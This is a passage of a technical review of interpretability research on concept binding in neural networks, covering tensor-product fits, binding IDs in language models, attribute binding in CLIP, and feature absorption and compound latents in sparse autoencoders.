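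Now suppose the parts are "actor as subject", "chef as object" and so on. The factors are then the identities of the subject and the object, and the table contains four sentences, including "the chef will see the chef". Each sentence's vector is the sum of a subject vector and an object vector, so the interaction term is exactly zero. The activations are the same as before.

With the second choice of parts, one could give each word-in-role pair its own vector instead of multiplying. A thousand nouns in ten roles would then need 10,000 vectors, whereas the tensor product needs only 1,010, one per noun and one per role. As with the multiplied colours and shapes, only the product lets someone who knows "chef" as a subject calculate "chef as object" without having seen an example.

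### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Smolensky's tensor products are a design, but a trained network may arrive at something equivalent without one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this by fitting tensor products to the activations of networks that other people, or a standard training procedure, had produced. The researcher lists the filler-role pairs in each input. An optimiser then finds filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* that together come closest to the real activation *h*:

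$$h\approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here "vec" writes the table of products as one long list, and *W* maps that list to an activation of the right size.

Zhang and McCoy began with six small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Each network copied or reversed sequences of six numbers drawn from a set of twenty. Its encoder compressed the whole sequence into a single activation, and its decoder produced the answer from that activation. When the decoder was given the fitted activation instead of the real one, it produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time on average. The fits explained 94% of the variance in the activations. The lowest figure was 83%, for a simple recurrent network that reversed its input. That network's decoder still made no errors with the fitted activations, so the remaining 17% of the variance wasn't necessary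 for producing the correct answer.

For natural language, they used sentences like the ones above, with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. Every combination occurs once, giving 29,645 sentences. They examined three language models, using the last-layer activation at the full stop, and three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. The table gives R-squared on held-out sentences. The last column is for sparse autoencoders that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fits.

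| Model | Type | Fitted tensor products | Autoencoder built from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 | 0.98 |

These autoencoders belong to a larger argument. Researchers have several methods for analysing activations, and Zhang and McCoy derive four of them from the tensor product formula:

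- Analogies. If two sentences differ only in their subject, everything else cancels when one subtracts their activations, which leaves the difference between two subjects. Adding this difference to another sentence should change its subject in the same way, much as in the word2vec analogies. Differences calculated from the fits worked as well as differences between real activations, or better.
- Probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to identify one property from an activation, such as the subject. Unbinding is a linear operation, so one can calculate a probe from the unbinding vector without training it. For Qwen3-8B, the calculated probes identified subject, verb and object with 98% to 100% accuracy. For ModernBERT's subjects they reached 90%, compared with 99% for a trained probe.
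- Sparse autoencoders. These had one latent for each of the 159 word-role pairs. When Zhang and McCoy compared a sentence that contained a given pair with one that didn't, the pair's latent was stronger on the first sentence at least 95% of the time on average in every model.
- Activation patching. In this method, researchers replace one activation with the activation from another prompt and observe how the output changes. The prompts stated that an actor, or a linguist, will see a student, and ended with a passive sentence whose last word was missing. Replacements that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fits had almost the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions in all three language models.

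### Products or merely sums

These successes don't show that words and roles are bound by tensor products. The filler vectors in the sentence fits had 128 or 256 numbers, but the sentences contained only 82 different words, so *W* can assign any vector to each word-role pair. The fit would be just as good if "chef as subject" had nothing in common with "chef as object". A high R-squared therefore supports only a sum of word-in-role vectors. The analogies, autoencoders and patches have the same limitation, because they require only that changing the subject replace one vector with another.

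Separating the two hypotheses requires leaving out some word-role pairs and predicting them from the rest. Zhang and McCoy did this for the number sequences by removing one number-position pair at each of the six positions. They then tested the fits on sequences that contained at least one missing pair, and the decoder still produced the correct sequence 94% of the time on average (range 82% to 100%). A fit that had no information about a missing pair would have failed on nearly all of these sequences, so this is strong evidence that the small networks reuse a number's vector across positions.

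Zhang and McCoy repeated the test with the embedding models, leaving out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. R-squared averaged 0.95 on sentences containing a left-out pair, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. This is encouraging, but a high score is easier to achieve here because nearly all of these sentences also contain a verb and another noun in familiar roles, and the two researchers give no baseline for how much those contribute. They did not run the test on the three language models, so the evidence for those models does not yet favour products over a plain sum of word-in-role vectors.

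The plain sum of word-in-role vectors leaves 26% to 36% of the variance unexplained in the language models' activations and 6% to 10% in the embedding models. Because the data contain every combination of subject, verb and object, the best possible sum consists exactly of the mean and the single-factor terms of a three-factor split, and the remainder is interaction between subject, verb and object. The percentages are upper limits on this interaction, because imperfect fitting adds to the remainder. In the test with missing pairs, the fits for the same embedding models reached 0.96 to 0.99 on ordinary sentences, several points higher than in the main experiment.

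Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fitted sum matches the language models less well because nothing in their training requires the activation at a full stop to summarise the sentence. The fitted sum gives "chef as object" the same strength in every sentence, whereas an autoencoder measures the strength from the activation, which lets it explain 98% or 99% of the variance in the language models. Most of what the sum misses therefore seems to lie along directions that the fit supplies, at strengths that change with the rest of the sentence. For example, "chef as object" might be stronger after "help" than after "see".

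The sentences also limit what one can conclude about grammar. Zhang and McCoy assigned the roles by hand, and every sentence follows the same template, so the subject is always the second word. Using the roles "second word" and "last word" would give exactly the same results. Active and passive sentences describing the same event would distinguish role from position, since the person who does the seeing comes first in one and last in the other. Zhang and McCoy leave more variable structures, such as syntax trees, to future work.

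### Keeping track of who lives where

So far, one activation had to hold a whole sentence. A language model also keeps an activation for every earlier token, which allows a different solution. Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob is in. The model can't have learned the answer in training, so it has to bind each name to a country while it processes the prompt.

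Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach a label to each member of a pair. They call it a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" carry the first label, "Bob" and "Thailand" the second, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose label matches his. The labels are vectors, and the model simply adds them to the content:

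$$\text{name: } f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\text{country: } f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is the name, *a* is the country and *k* is the number of the pair. To estimate the difference between the two labels, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations for countries in first place and for countries in second place over 500 samples. They subtracted the first average from the second so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first country in a prompt and subtracted it from the second, which should swap the labels without changing the countries.

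As expected, LLaMA-30B behaved as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Its accuracy, measured against the original prompt, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels of the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels are not specific to countries. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with labels from a task about fruit, 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from one about short biographies, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% for guessing. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

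In a two-factor split of content and label, this representation has no interaction term. Addition works here because each name and each country has its own activation. If the model added all four activations, the sum would contain Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and two copies of each label no matter who lived where, so the binding would be lost, as it is in the plain sum of "actor" and "chef". Keeping the activations separate postpones the interaction until the model answers the question and has to compare labels. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention makes this comparison. Attention passes information between a transformer's tokens, and it scores a pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from one with numbers from the other.

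### Longer lists need more than position

Feng and Steinhardt's prompts contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. The positional mechanism finds the relevant group's place in the list and retrieves whatever is there. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

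To tell these apart, they ran a model on two prompts about what people love and copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first.

| Prompt | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 3rd pair | 4th pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Second | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

If the copied activation encodes "second pair", the model should now answer "jam" to the first prompt. If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it carries none of this information, the answer would stay "tea".

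In lists of twenty groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest were words from neighbouring groups. This would make sense if position works like Feng and Steinhardt's labels, because they found that a model confuses labels whose vectors lie close together. The other two mechanisms then supply the precision that position lacks.

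The reflexive mechanism follows from left-to-right processing. Suppose the prompt includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea. Because "tea" comes after "Tim", the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about it. A search for a name labeled "tea" would therefore fail, so the model needs a pointer to "Tim" instead. In the experiments, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last.

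To test how the three mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of each possible answer as the sum of a broad hump around the indicated position and a sharp spike for each of the other two mechanisms. The weight of each spike depends on its place in the list. For Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the predicted and actual output probabilities was 0.95, where 1 means identical. Using position alone, as a single spike, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. Removing the positional term from the full model lowered the score to 0.67.

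A sum of three signals thus predicts the output well, although the signals are not fully independent. When the positional and lexical mechanisms indicate groups close to each other, the lexical signal grows and the positional one shrinks. The general pattern held in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but all of them are now at least two generations old. Long filler text weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

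### Red cubes and blue spheres

The same problem is more severe in models that compare images with text. CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image by how closely their vectors align. If each vector were just a sum of concepts, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would match "a blue cube and a red sphere" as well as it matches the correct caption. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for such models, lists such attribute swaps as a characteristic failure.

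*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP compared an image of a red square and a green circle with the prompt "a green square". A map of the image regions that influenced the match highlighted both shapes, although neither was a green square. This is only one image, but the result is what one would expect if colour and shape contribute separately.

However, the vectors are not plain sums. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) points out that probes can often recover which objects are present from an image's or a caption's vector alone. Each vector must therefore contain some information about which colour belongs to which shape, and the failure appears when CLIP compares an image's vector with a caption's. The paper attributes this failure to the rule that combines concepts into objects, for example "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube. In CLIP,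 this rule is too complicated for a simple neural network to reproduce.

A tensor product is a simple rule because it treats every colour and every shape the same way. If image and caption both followed one such rule, learning to match red cubes and blue spheres would also help with blue cubes. With a rule closer to a lookup table, the model has to learn each combination separately, in a way that makes image and caption match. Training on enough combinations can prevent this. In the same work, models with CLIP's two-part design, trained from scratch on artificial scenes with several objects, learned simple binding rules and applied them correctly to objects they had not encountered. The design therefore doesn't rule out binding, although artificial scenes have far fewer concepts than photographs from the web.

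Vision-language models that generate text don't have to compress an image into one vector, so they can bind as language models do. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that such models label objects by their location in the image, regardless of what the objects are. When a model assigned a colour to the wrong shape, they could trace the error to a failure of these labels. Locations are less reliable labels in crowded scenes, and *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies misassigned attributes among many objects of the same kind.

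## Compound concepts in sparse autoencoders

A single latent for blue squares can come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the model, which may simply add "blue" and "square".

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of latents that represent compound concepts. The data were motivated by coloured shapes but contained only four features, two of one kind, which we can call red and blue, and two of another, which we can call circle and square. Every input had one colour and one shape, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A tiny network compressed each input into two activations, with red and blue at opposite ends of one axis and circle and square at opposite ends of the other. Anders and colleagues trained autoencoders on these activations. The latents mostly pointed along the diagonals, so there was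 one for blue squares and one for red circles, but none for blue in general.

### Why one latent costs less than two

A standard sparse autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths of its latents:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction, $z_i$ is the strength of latent *i*, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Every latent's direction has a fixed length of 1, because longer directions would allow arbitrarily small strengths.

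Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so the activation for a blue square is (1, 1). With one latent for each part, both have strength 1 and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the sum has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the compound latent's penalty is 29% lower.

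This calculation assumes that colour and shape are equally strong. A strong blue with a faint square lies off the diagonal, so a second diagonal latent has to correct the first. Their activations then add up to √2 times the larger of the two strengths. If both strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, this total averages 0.94, only 6% below the average of 1 for separate latents. Yet the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more consistently with such data than with equal strengths.

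A reader of the post objected that in the equal-strength data every activation lies on a diagonal, so the pairs are the natural parts and the autoencoder has made no mistake, and Anders agreed. The activations would be the same if the data consisted of four indivisible objects instead of combinations of colours and shapes.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. The autoencoders found the separate parts more often, but not reliably. The penalty can't explain these failures, because with such data it averaged 0.63 for four latents representing the parts and 0.77 for four representing the pairs. Training probably got stuck in poor solutions, as another reader suspected had happened in the first experiment.

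Compound latents also take up space in the dictionary. In this toy example, two colours and two shapes make four parts and four pairs, so representing the pairs takes no more latents than representing the parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, the parts take twenty latents and the pairs take a hundred. One would therefore expect larger dictionaries to contain more compounds of this kind.

Many newer autoencoders don't penalize activation strengths and instead allow a fixed number of active latents, such as 64. Merging two latents into one lets another latent be active, so the incentive to merge remains as long as the limit is tight.

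### Feature splitting and feature absorption

A broad latent in a small autoencoder is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One autoencoder for this model has separate latents for words that start with lowercase "l" and words that start with uppercase "L". A classifier that uses both latents recognises the letter much better than one that uses either alone. This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who finds the two latents can combine them.

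Feature absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An autoencoder with two latents can represent these concepts in two ways:

| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| First latent is on for | all words that start with S | all words that start with S except "short" |
| Second latent is on for | "short" | "short" |
| Second latent's direction | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |
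| Latents on for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the second solution, the latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction itself, so the first latent can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect. Giving each of the hundred pairs of colours and shapes its own latent takes a larger dictionary, but absorption needs no more latents than the separate solution, so a small dictionary does not prevent it. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1 as the second latent absorbs more of the first. It reaches 1 because they let the combined direction be longer than 1.

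An experiment on artificial data with four perpendicular features confirmed this. One feature appeared in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When one of the rarer features appeared only together with the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent was inactive whenever the rarer feature was present. The other two latents didn't change.

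Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the common feature varied, its latent typically activated at 0.22 instead of 1 if the rarer feature was also present. When the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the latent activated at 0.67 on inputs containing both. Absorption can therefore occur even if the rarer feature does not always imply the common one.

To study absorption in Gemma, Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". In one autoencoder, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" in its various spellings activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe trained to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it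 contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

The researchers then ablated the "short" latent, which greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. This is direct evidence that the model's activation at "short" contains the same "starts with S" direction as at other words and that the model uses it, even though the dictionary has no separate entry for it there.

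Comparing sets of active latents is therefore risky. If the latent for "shovel" turns off when someone adds "yellow", the model may still represent the shovel, with another latent now supplying the shovel direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latent is completely off and a single other latent has by far the largest effect when ablated. The measure also works only up to layer 17 in Gemma, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

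### Breaking up "Einstein"

If the latents of a large autoencoder are compounds, a second autoencoder might be able to split them into their parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in the set consists of others.

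They first tested completeness by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes. If adding a latent from a larger autoencoder reduces a smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error grows, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now adds it twice. Both outcomes were common. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", which had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768. Other latents in the larger autoencoders resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

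To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 directions of a large autoencoder as data and trained a second autoencoder on them. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It could not memorise the directions, so it had to find components that many of them share. Some of the results are easy to interpret:

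| Original latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with E |
| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The initial letters are expected from absorption. If the latent for "Einstein" has absorbed "starts with E", decomposing the latent should reveal the direction for "starts with E".

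The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest counterpart from an ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. They conclude that larger autoencoders combine the concepts of smaller ones as well as adding new ones, so no dictionary size gives a list of concepts that is both complete and atomic, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Zhang and McCoy chose a size that gave each word-role pair its own latent.

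However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. The rest may be specific to Einstein, reflect an interaction between "German" and "scientist", or result from a poor fit. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the original latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the components usually relate to the right subject, but a rough idea of the topic was often enough to choose correctly because the four wrong options were random latents.

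The experiment analysed the directions of a dictionary, so it can't establish how GPT-2 represents Einstein. GPT-2 might have a direction for him separate from "scientist" and "German", and the autoencoder might have merged all three because they usually occur together. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist.

### A penalty on compound latents

In April 2026 an independent researcher turned the meta-SAE from a diagnostic tool into part of the training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a main autoencoder and a meta-SAE in alternation. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main autoencoder's directions, and the main autoencoder pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

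$$p_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i-\hat w_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, $\hat w_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and, with the setting that worked best ($\sigma^2=1$), falls to 0.37 when the squared error reaches 1. Training adds the average of these penalties, multiplied by a weight, to the autoencoder's usual loss. A direction that is the sum of a few common components therefore receives a high penalty.

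Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents, of which 64 could be active on average. The main results compare it with an otherwise identical autoencoder trained alone:

| | Trained alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between latents (absolute) | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score (−1 to 1) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
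| Increase in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The correlation measures how much more or less often two latents are on together than expected by chance. For the interpretability score, one language model describes a latent, and a judge model uses the description to tell real examples from altered ones. The last row shows how much worse GPT-2 predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

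The gain in interpretability is statistically clear but small, as only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the other autoencoder. The evidence for lower correlation is weaker. Compared with four more autoencoders trained alone, whose correlation averaged about 0.00215, the reduction is only about 2%. Levinson cites these four runs as evidence that chance variation is small, but their results also suggest that the original comparison was unusually favourable. The strongest penalty raised correlations by 3% to 4% and reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when they overlap for a good reason.

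In the examples, the penalty separated different meanings of a word. The ordinary autoencoder had one latent for "too", while the one trained with the penalty had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" split into three, for uses such as "let's go", "let me now turn to" and giving permission. In Gemma 2 9B, the food and browser meanings of "cookies" separated. Levinson regards the Gemma results as preliminary because training had not fully converged.

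The latents in these examples group alternatives together. The one for "too", for example, is on for either meaning of the word, whereas a latent for blue squares is on only when both parts are present. Splitting latents of the first kind doesn't show that the method also splits latents like the one for blue squares. Levinson also doesn't test whether GPT-2 uses the new directions, so the evidence concerns only the dictionary. If the model's own directions for related concepts overlap, penalizing shared components could make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

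### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that autoencoders can find basic units after all. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and write each activation as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are the directions of *M* basic features, called atoms, and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. They prove that this description is unique under three assumptions:

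- Each activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* atoms.
- No combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out. This ensures that the strengths can be recovered from the activation.
- Every set of *K* atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. They must not always be equal, for example.

No other dictionary that meets the second condition and reproduces every activation exactly can use fewer than *K* latents for every input. If such a dictionary has fewer latents in total than there are atoms, some inputs require at least 2*K* latents.

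The blue squares in the toy example don't contradict the theorem, because they break its third assumption. Red and blue never occur together, and colour and shape can always have equal strength, so a dictionary of pairs describes every input with one latent instead of two. If the parts combine freely, compounds lose this advantage. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement and has one word for both. To describe a tree alone, that person would need to add a second word meaning "no pavement". The theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it doesn't show that they do. It also requires exact reconstruction, which real autoencoders never achieve.

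Their second result, the recovery principle, covers approximate reconstruction and dictionaries too small to hold every atom. An autoencoder with *m* latents should recover the most common atoms first, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. The proof guarantees recovery of an atom if its frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all atoms beyond the *m*th. It assumes that the autoencoder's limit on active latents matches *K*, that its error is close to the lowest possible, and that each atom appears reasonably often without any given other atom.

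The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th atom falls as 1/*i*², an autoencoder four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than guaranteed.

"Short" and "starts with S" violate the last assumption, because "short" never appears without "starts with S". Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for such hierarchies. It guarantees latents that are on for the right inputs, though their directions may still mix the two concepts. This is compatible with Chanin and colleagues' proof because the assumptions differ. For complete absorption, the strength of the "starts with S" latent must equal the strength of "starts with S" minus that of "short". This works when both are 1, because the difference is 0. Peng and colleagues assume that "short" is sometimes the stronger of the two, which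 would make the difference negative, and a latent's strength can't be negative. They also limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing it, so there is no benefit to using fewer than the limit.

Tests of the theory used autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the first test, 73% of the directions in the Gemini autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger ones, compared with 69% for the other model. The second test compared autoencoders trained on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of their directions matched. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%.

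The third test concerned hierarchies such as words that start with "a" and words that start with "ab". According to the theory, a broad latent that splits in a medium-sized autoencoder should return in a large one. This happened with the latent for "a" in the Gemini model. The table shows the share of words with each beginning for which it was on:

| Latents in the autoencoder | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
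|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are latents whose directions combine several atoms. A small autoencoder has room for only one latent for the whole family, and that latent points mostly along "a" and activates for every member. A medium-sized one has latents for "a plus ab", "a plus ap" and so on, each of which activates only for its own group. A large one has room for separate latents for "a" and for each more specific beginning. The directions in the middle row fit this account, since the latent for "ab" also contained a substantial component of "a". However, Peng and colleagues calculated these components using the largest autoencoder's latents as the atoms, so they assumed that those latents are not compounds themselves.

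The broad latent may have returned mainly because of a higher limit on active latents, rather than larger size. The largest autoencoders could use 128 latents for each text, but the smallest only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the small ones' limit to 128, the broad latent no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too tight a limit. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders averaged only 35 to 44 active latents whatever their size, so the same restriction could have produced their compounds, though nobody has yet shown that a higher limit would remove them.

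The matches between autoencoders are also weaker evidence against compounds than they seem. A latent that points halfway between the perpendicular directions "blue" and "square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Peng and colleagues also counted more strictly, accepting a match only if neither latent had another candidate. "Blue" would fail this test if the other dictionary contained both "blue square" and "blue circle". In the comparison of different training texts, the stricter count hardly changed the result, at 25% to 57%. Whole families of compounds are therefore unlikely to explain the matches, but isolated compounds could still pass the stricter test.

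Different dictionaries can capture the same activations but split them into different parts. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders whose latents respond to products of the numbers in an activation. Versions built on different assumptions about the shape of concepts captured the same subspace of the activations but divided it into different latents.

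Peng and colleagues haven't tested the theory on the activations inside language models, where the other three studies found compounds and absorption. They call this a natural next step. An embedding model's vector is its final output, so there are no later layers in which to repeat Chanin and colleagues' ablation and test whether the model uses a part on its own.

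## Adding an adjective to a noun: which latents survive

If the latents active for a phrase are the union of those active for each word, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should turn on new latents without turning off any of the noun's. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this prediction in language models.

### A test with known features

Bolik and colleagues began with artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. A space of 50 dimensions held between 10 and 100 nearly perpendicular directions. Each direction was present in an input with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others and always at strength 1. They trained ordinary autoencoders on the sums of these directions, then presented each feature alone and every pair of features together. Three scores compare the expected set for a pair, which is the union of the two single sets,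 with the actual one:

- Recall is the share of the expected latents that are on.
- Precision is the share of the latents that are on that were expected.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose the union has ten latents, and the pair activates eight of them and two others. Recall and precision are then both 0.8, and the Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

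In the experiment, all three scores were typically between 0.8 and 1. The clearest shortfall was in narrow autoencoders on data with only ten features, where recall dropped but precision stayed close to 1, so the pairs lost some latents but gained hardly any. In a larger version, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the union failed badly when the dictionary was far too small. It recovered once the number of latents approached the number of features, or somewhat earlier with 5,000 features. Directions taken from a real autoencoder for Gemma gave a similar result, with the lowest scores at around 200 latents.

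An autoencoder can therefore produce unions when activations are exact sums, but the conditions were favourable. The features occurred independently, and compound latents lose their advantage in that case, according to Peng and colleagues' theorem. The test inputs were also much simpler than the training inputs. With a hundred features, an average training input contained twenty, while a test input contained one or two.

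### Up to five adjectives

For the language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains by hand. Each consists of a noun and five compatible adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition, which they added one at a time. They put every phrase into the same short sentence, such as "This is a yellow shovel." They then recorded the active set at the noun, where the activation can also reflect the adjectives. The lost-latent rate compares this set with the one for the bare noun:

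$$R=\frac{\lvert S(\text{noun})\setminus S(\text{adjectives}+\text{noun})\rvert}{\lvert S(\text{noun})\rvert}$$

Here *S* is the set of latents active at the noun, and the numerator is the number of latents that are on for the bare noun but off for the longer phrase. If 100 latents are on for "shovel" and 40 of them are off for "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%.

Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents turned off. This share rose with depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective turned off about half of the noun's latents. Five adjectives turned off roughly 20 percentage points more than one, with most of the increase coming early in the chain. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 Small.

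This is a large departure from the union, but the experiment lacks a control for changes unrelated to shovels. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows an article. The first adjective separates the two and moves the noun to a later position, so any latent for "noun after an article" would also turn off. Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it and found that the first adjective usually caused the largest loss of latents. They suggest that it moves the model from an isolated noun to a description, which later adjectives extend. Latents that respond to the preceding word would produce the same pattern. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is the shovel" would show how many latents a trivial change turns off.

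The rate also covers only half of the union claim, since it doesn't check whether the latents for "yellow" are on at the noun.

### Where the latents went

Bolik and colleagues next asked whether the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. They applied the autoencoder from the layer where a latent was missing to the activations of all earlier layers for the same phrase. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The share was lower in the first layers, which have few layers before them, and fell again in the later ones. It stayed at around 40% in Llama and reached about 80% in Mistral.

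They infer that the model still uses many of these latents, and that an autoencoder at a single layer misses them. This is plausible, because a model might process the noun's properties early and no longer need them at that position. But an autoencoder may be inaccurate on activations from layers it wasn't trained on, and they did not try ablating the latents, which is required to show that the model uses them.

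Bolik and colleagues also examined how far below their thresholds the lost latents were. The Gemma autoencoders calculate a value for each latent, called its pre-activation, and the latent is on only if this value exceeds a learned threshold. They call a pre-activation near zero if it is between minus the threshold and the threshold, and negative if it is lower. Among the latents that had been on earlier, about 80% were near zero at the noun and few were negative. They conclude that these latents were removed rather than suppressed.

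The latents that had never been on earlier followed no such pattern. Most were neither near zero throughout the earlier layers nor negative throughout.

### Losing a latent from an exact sum

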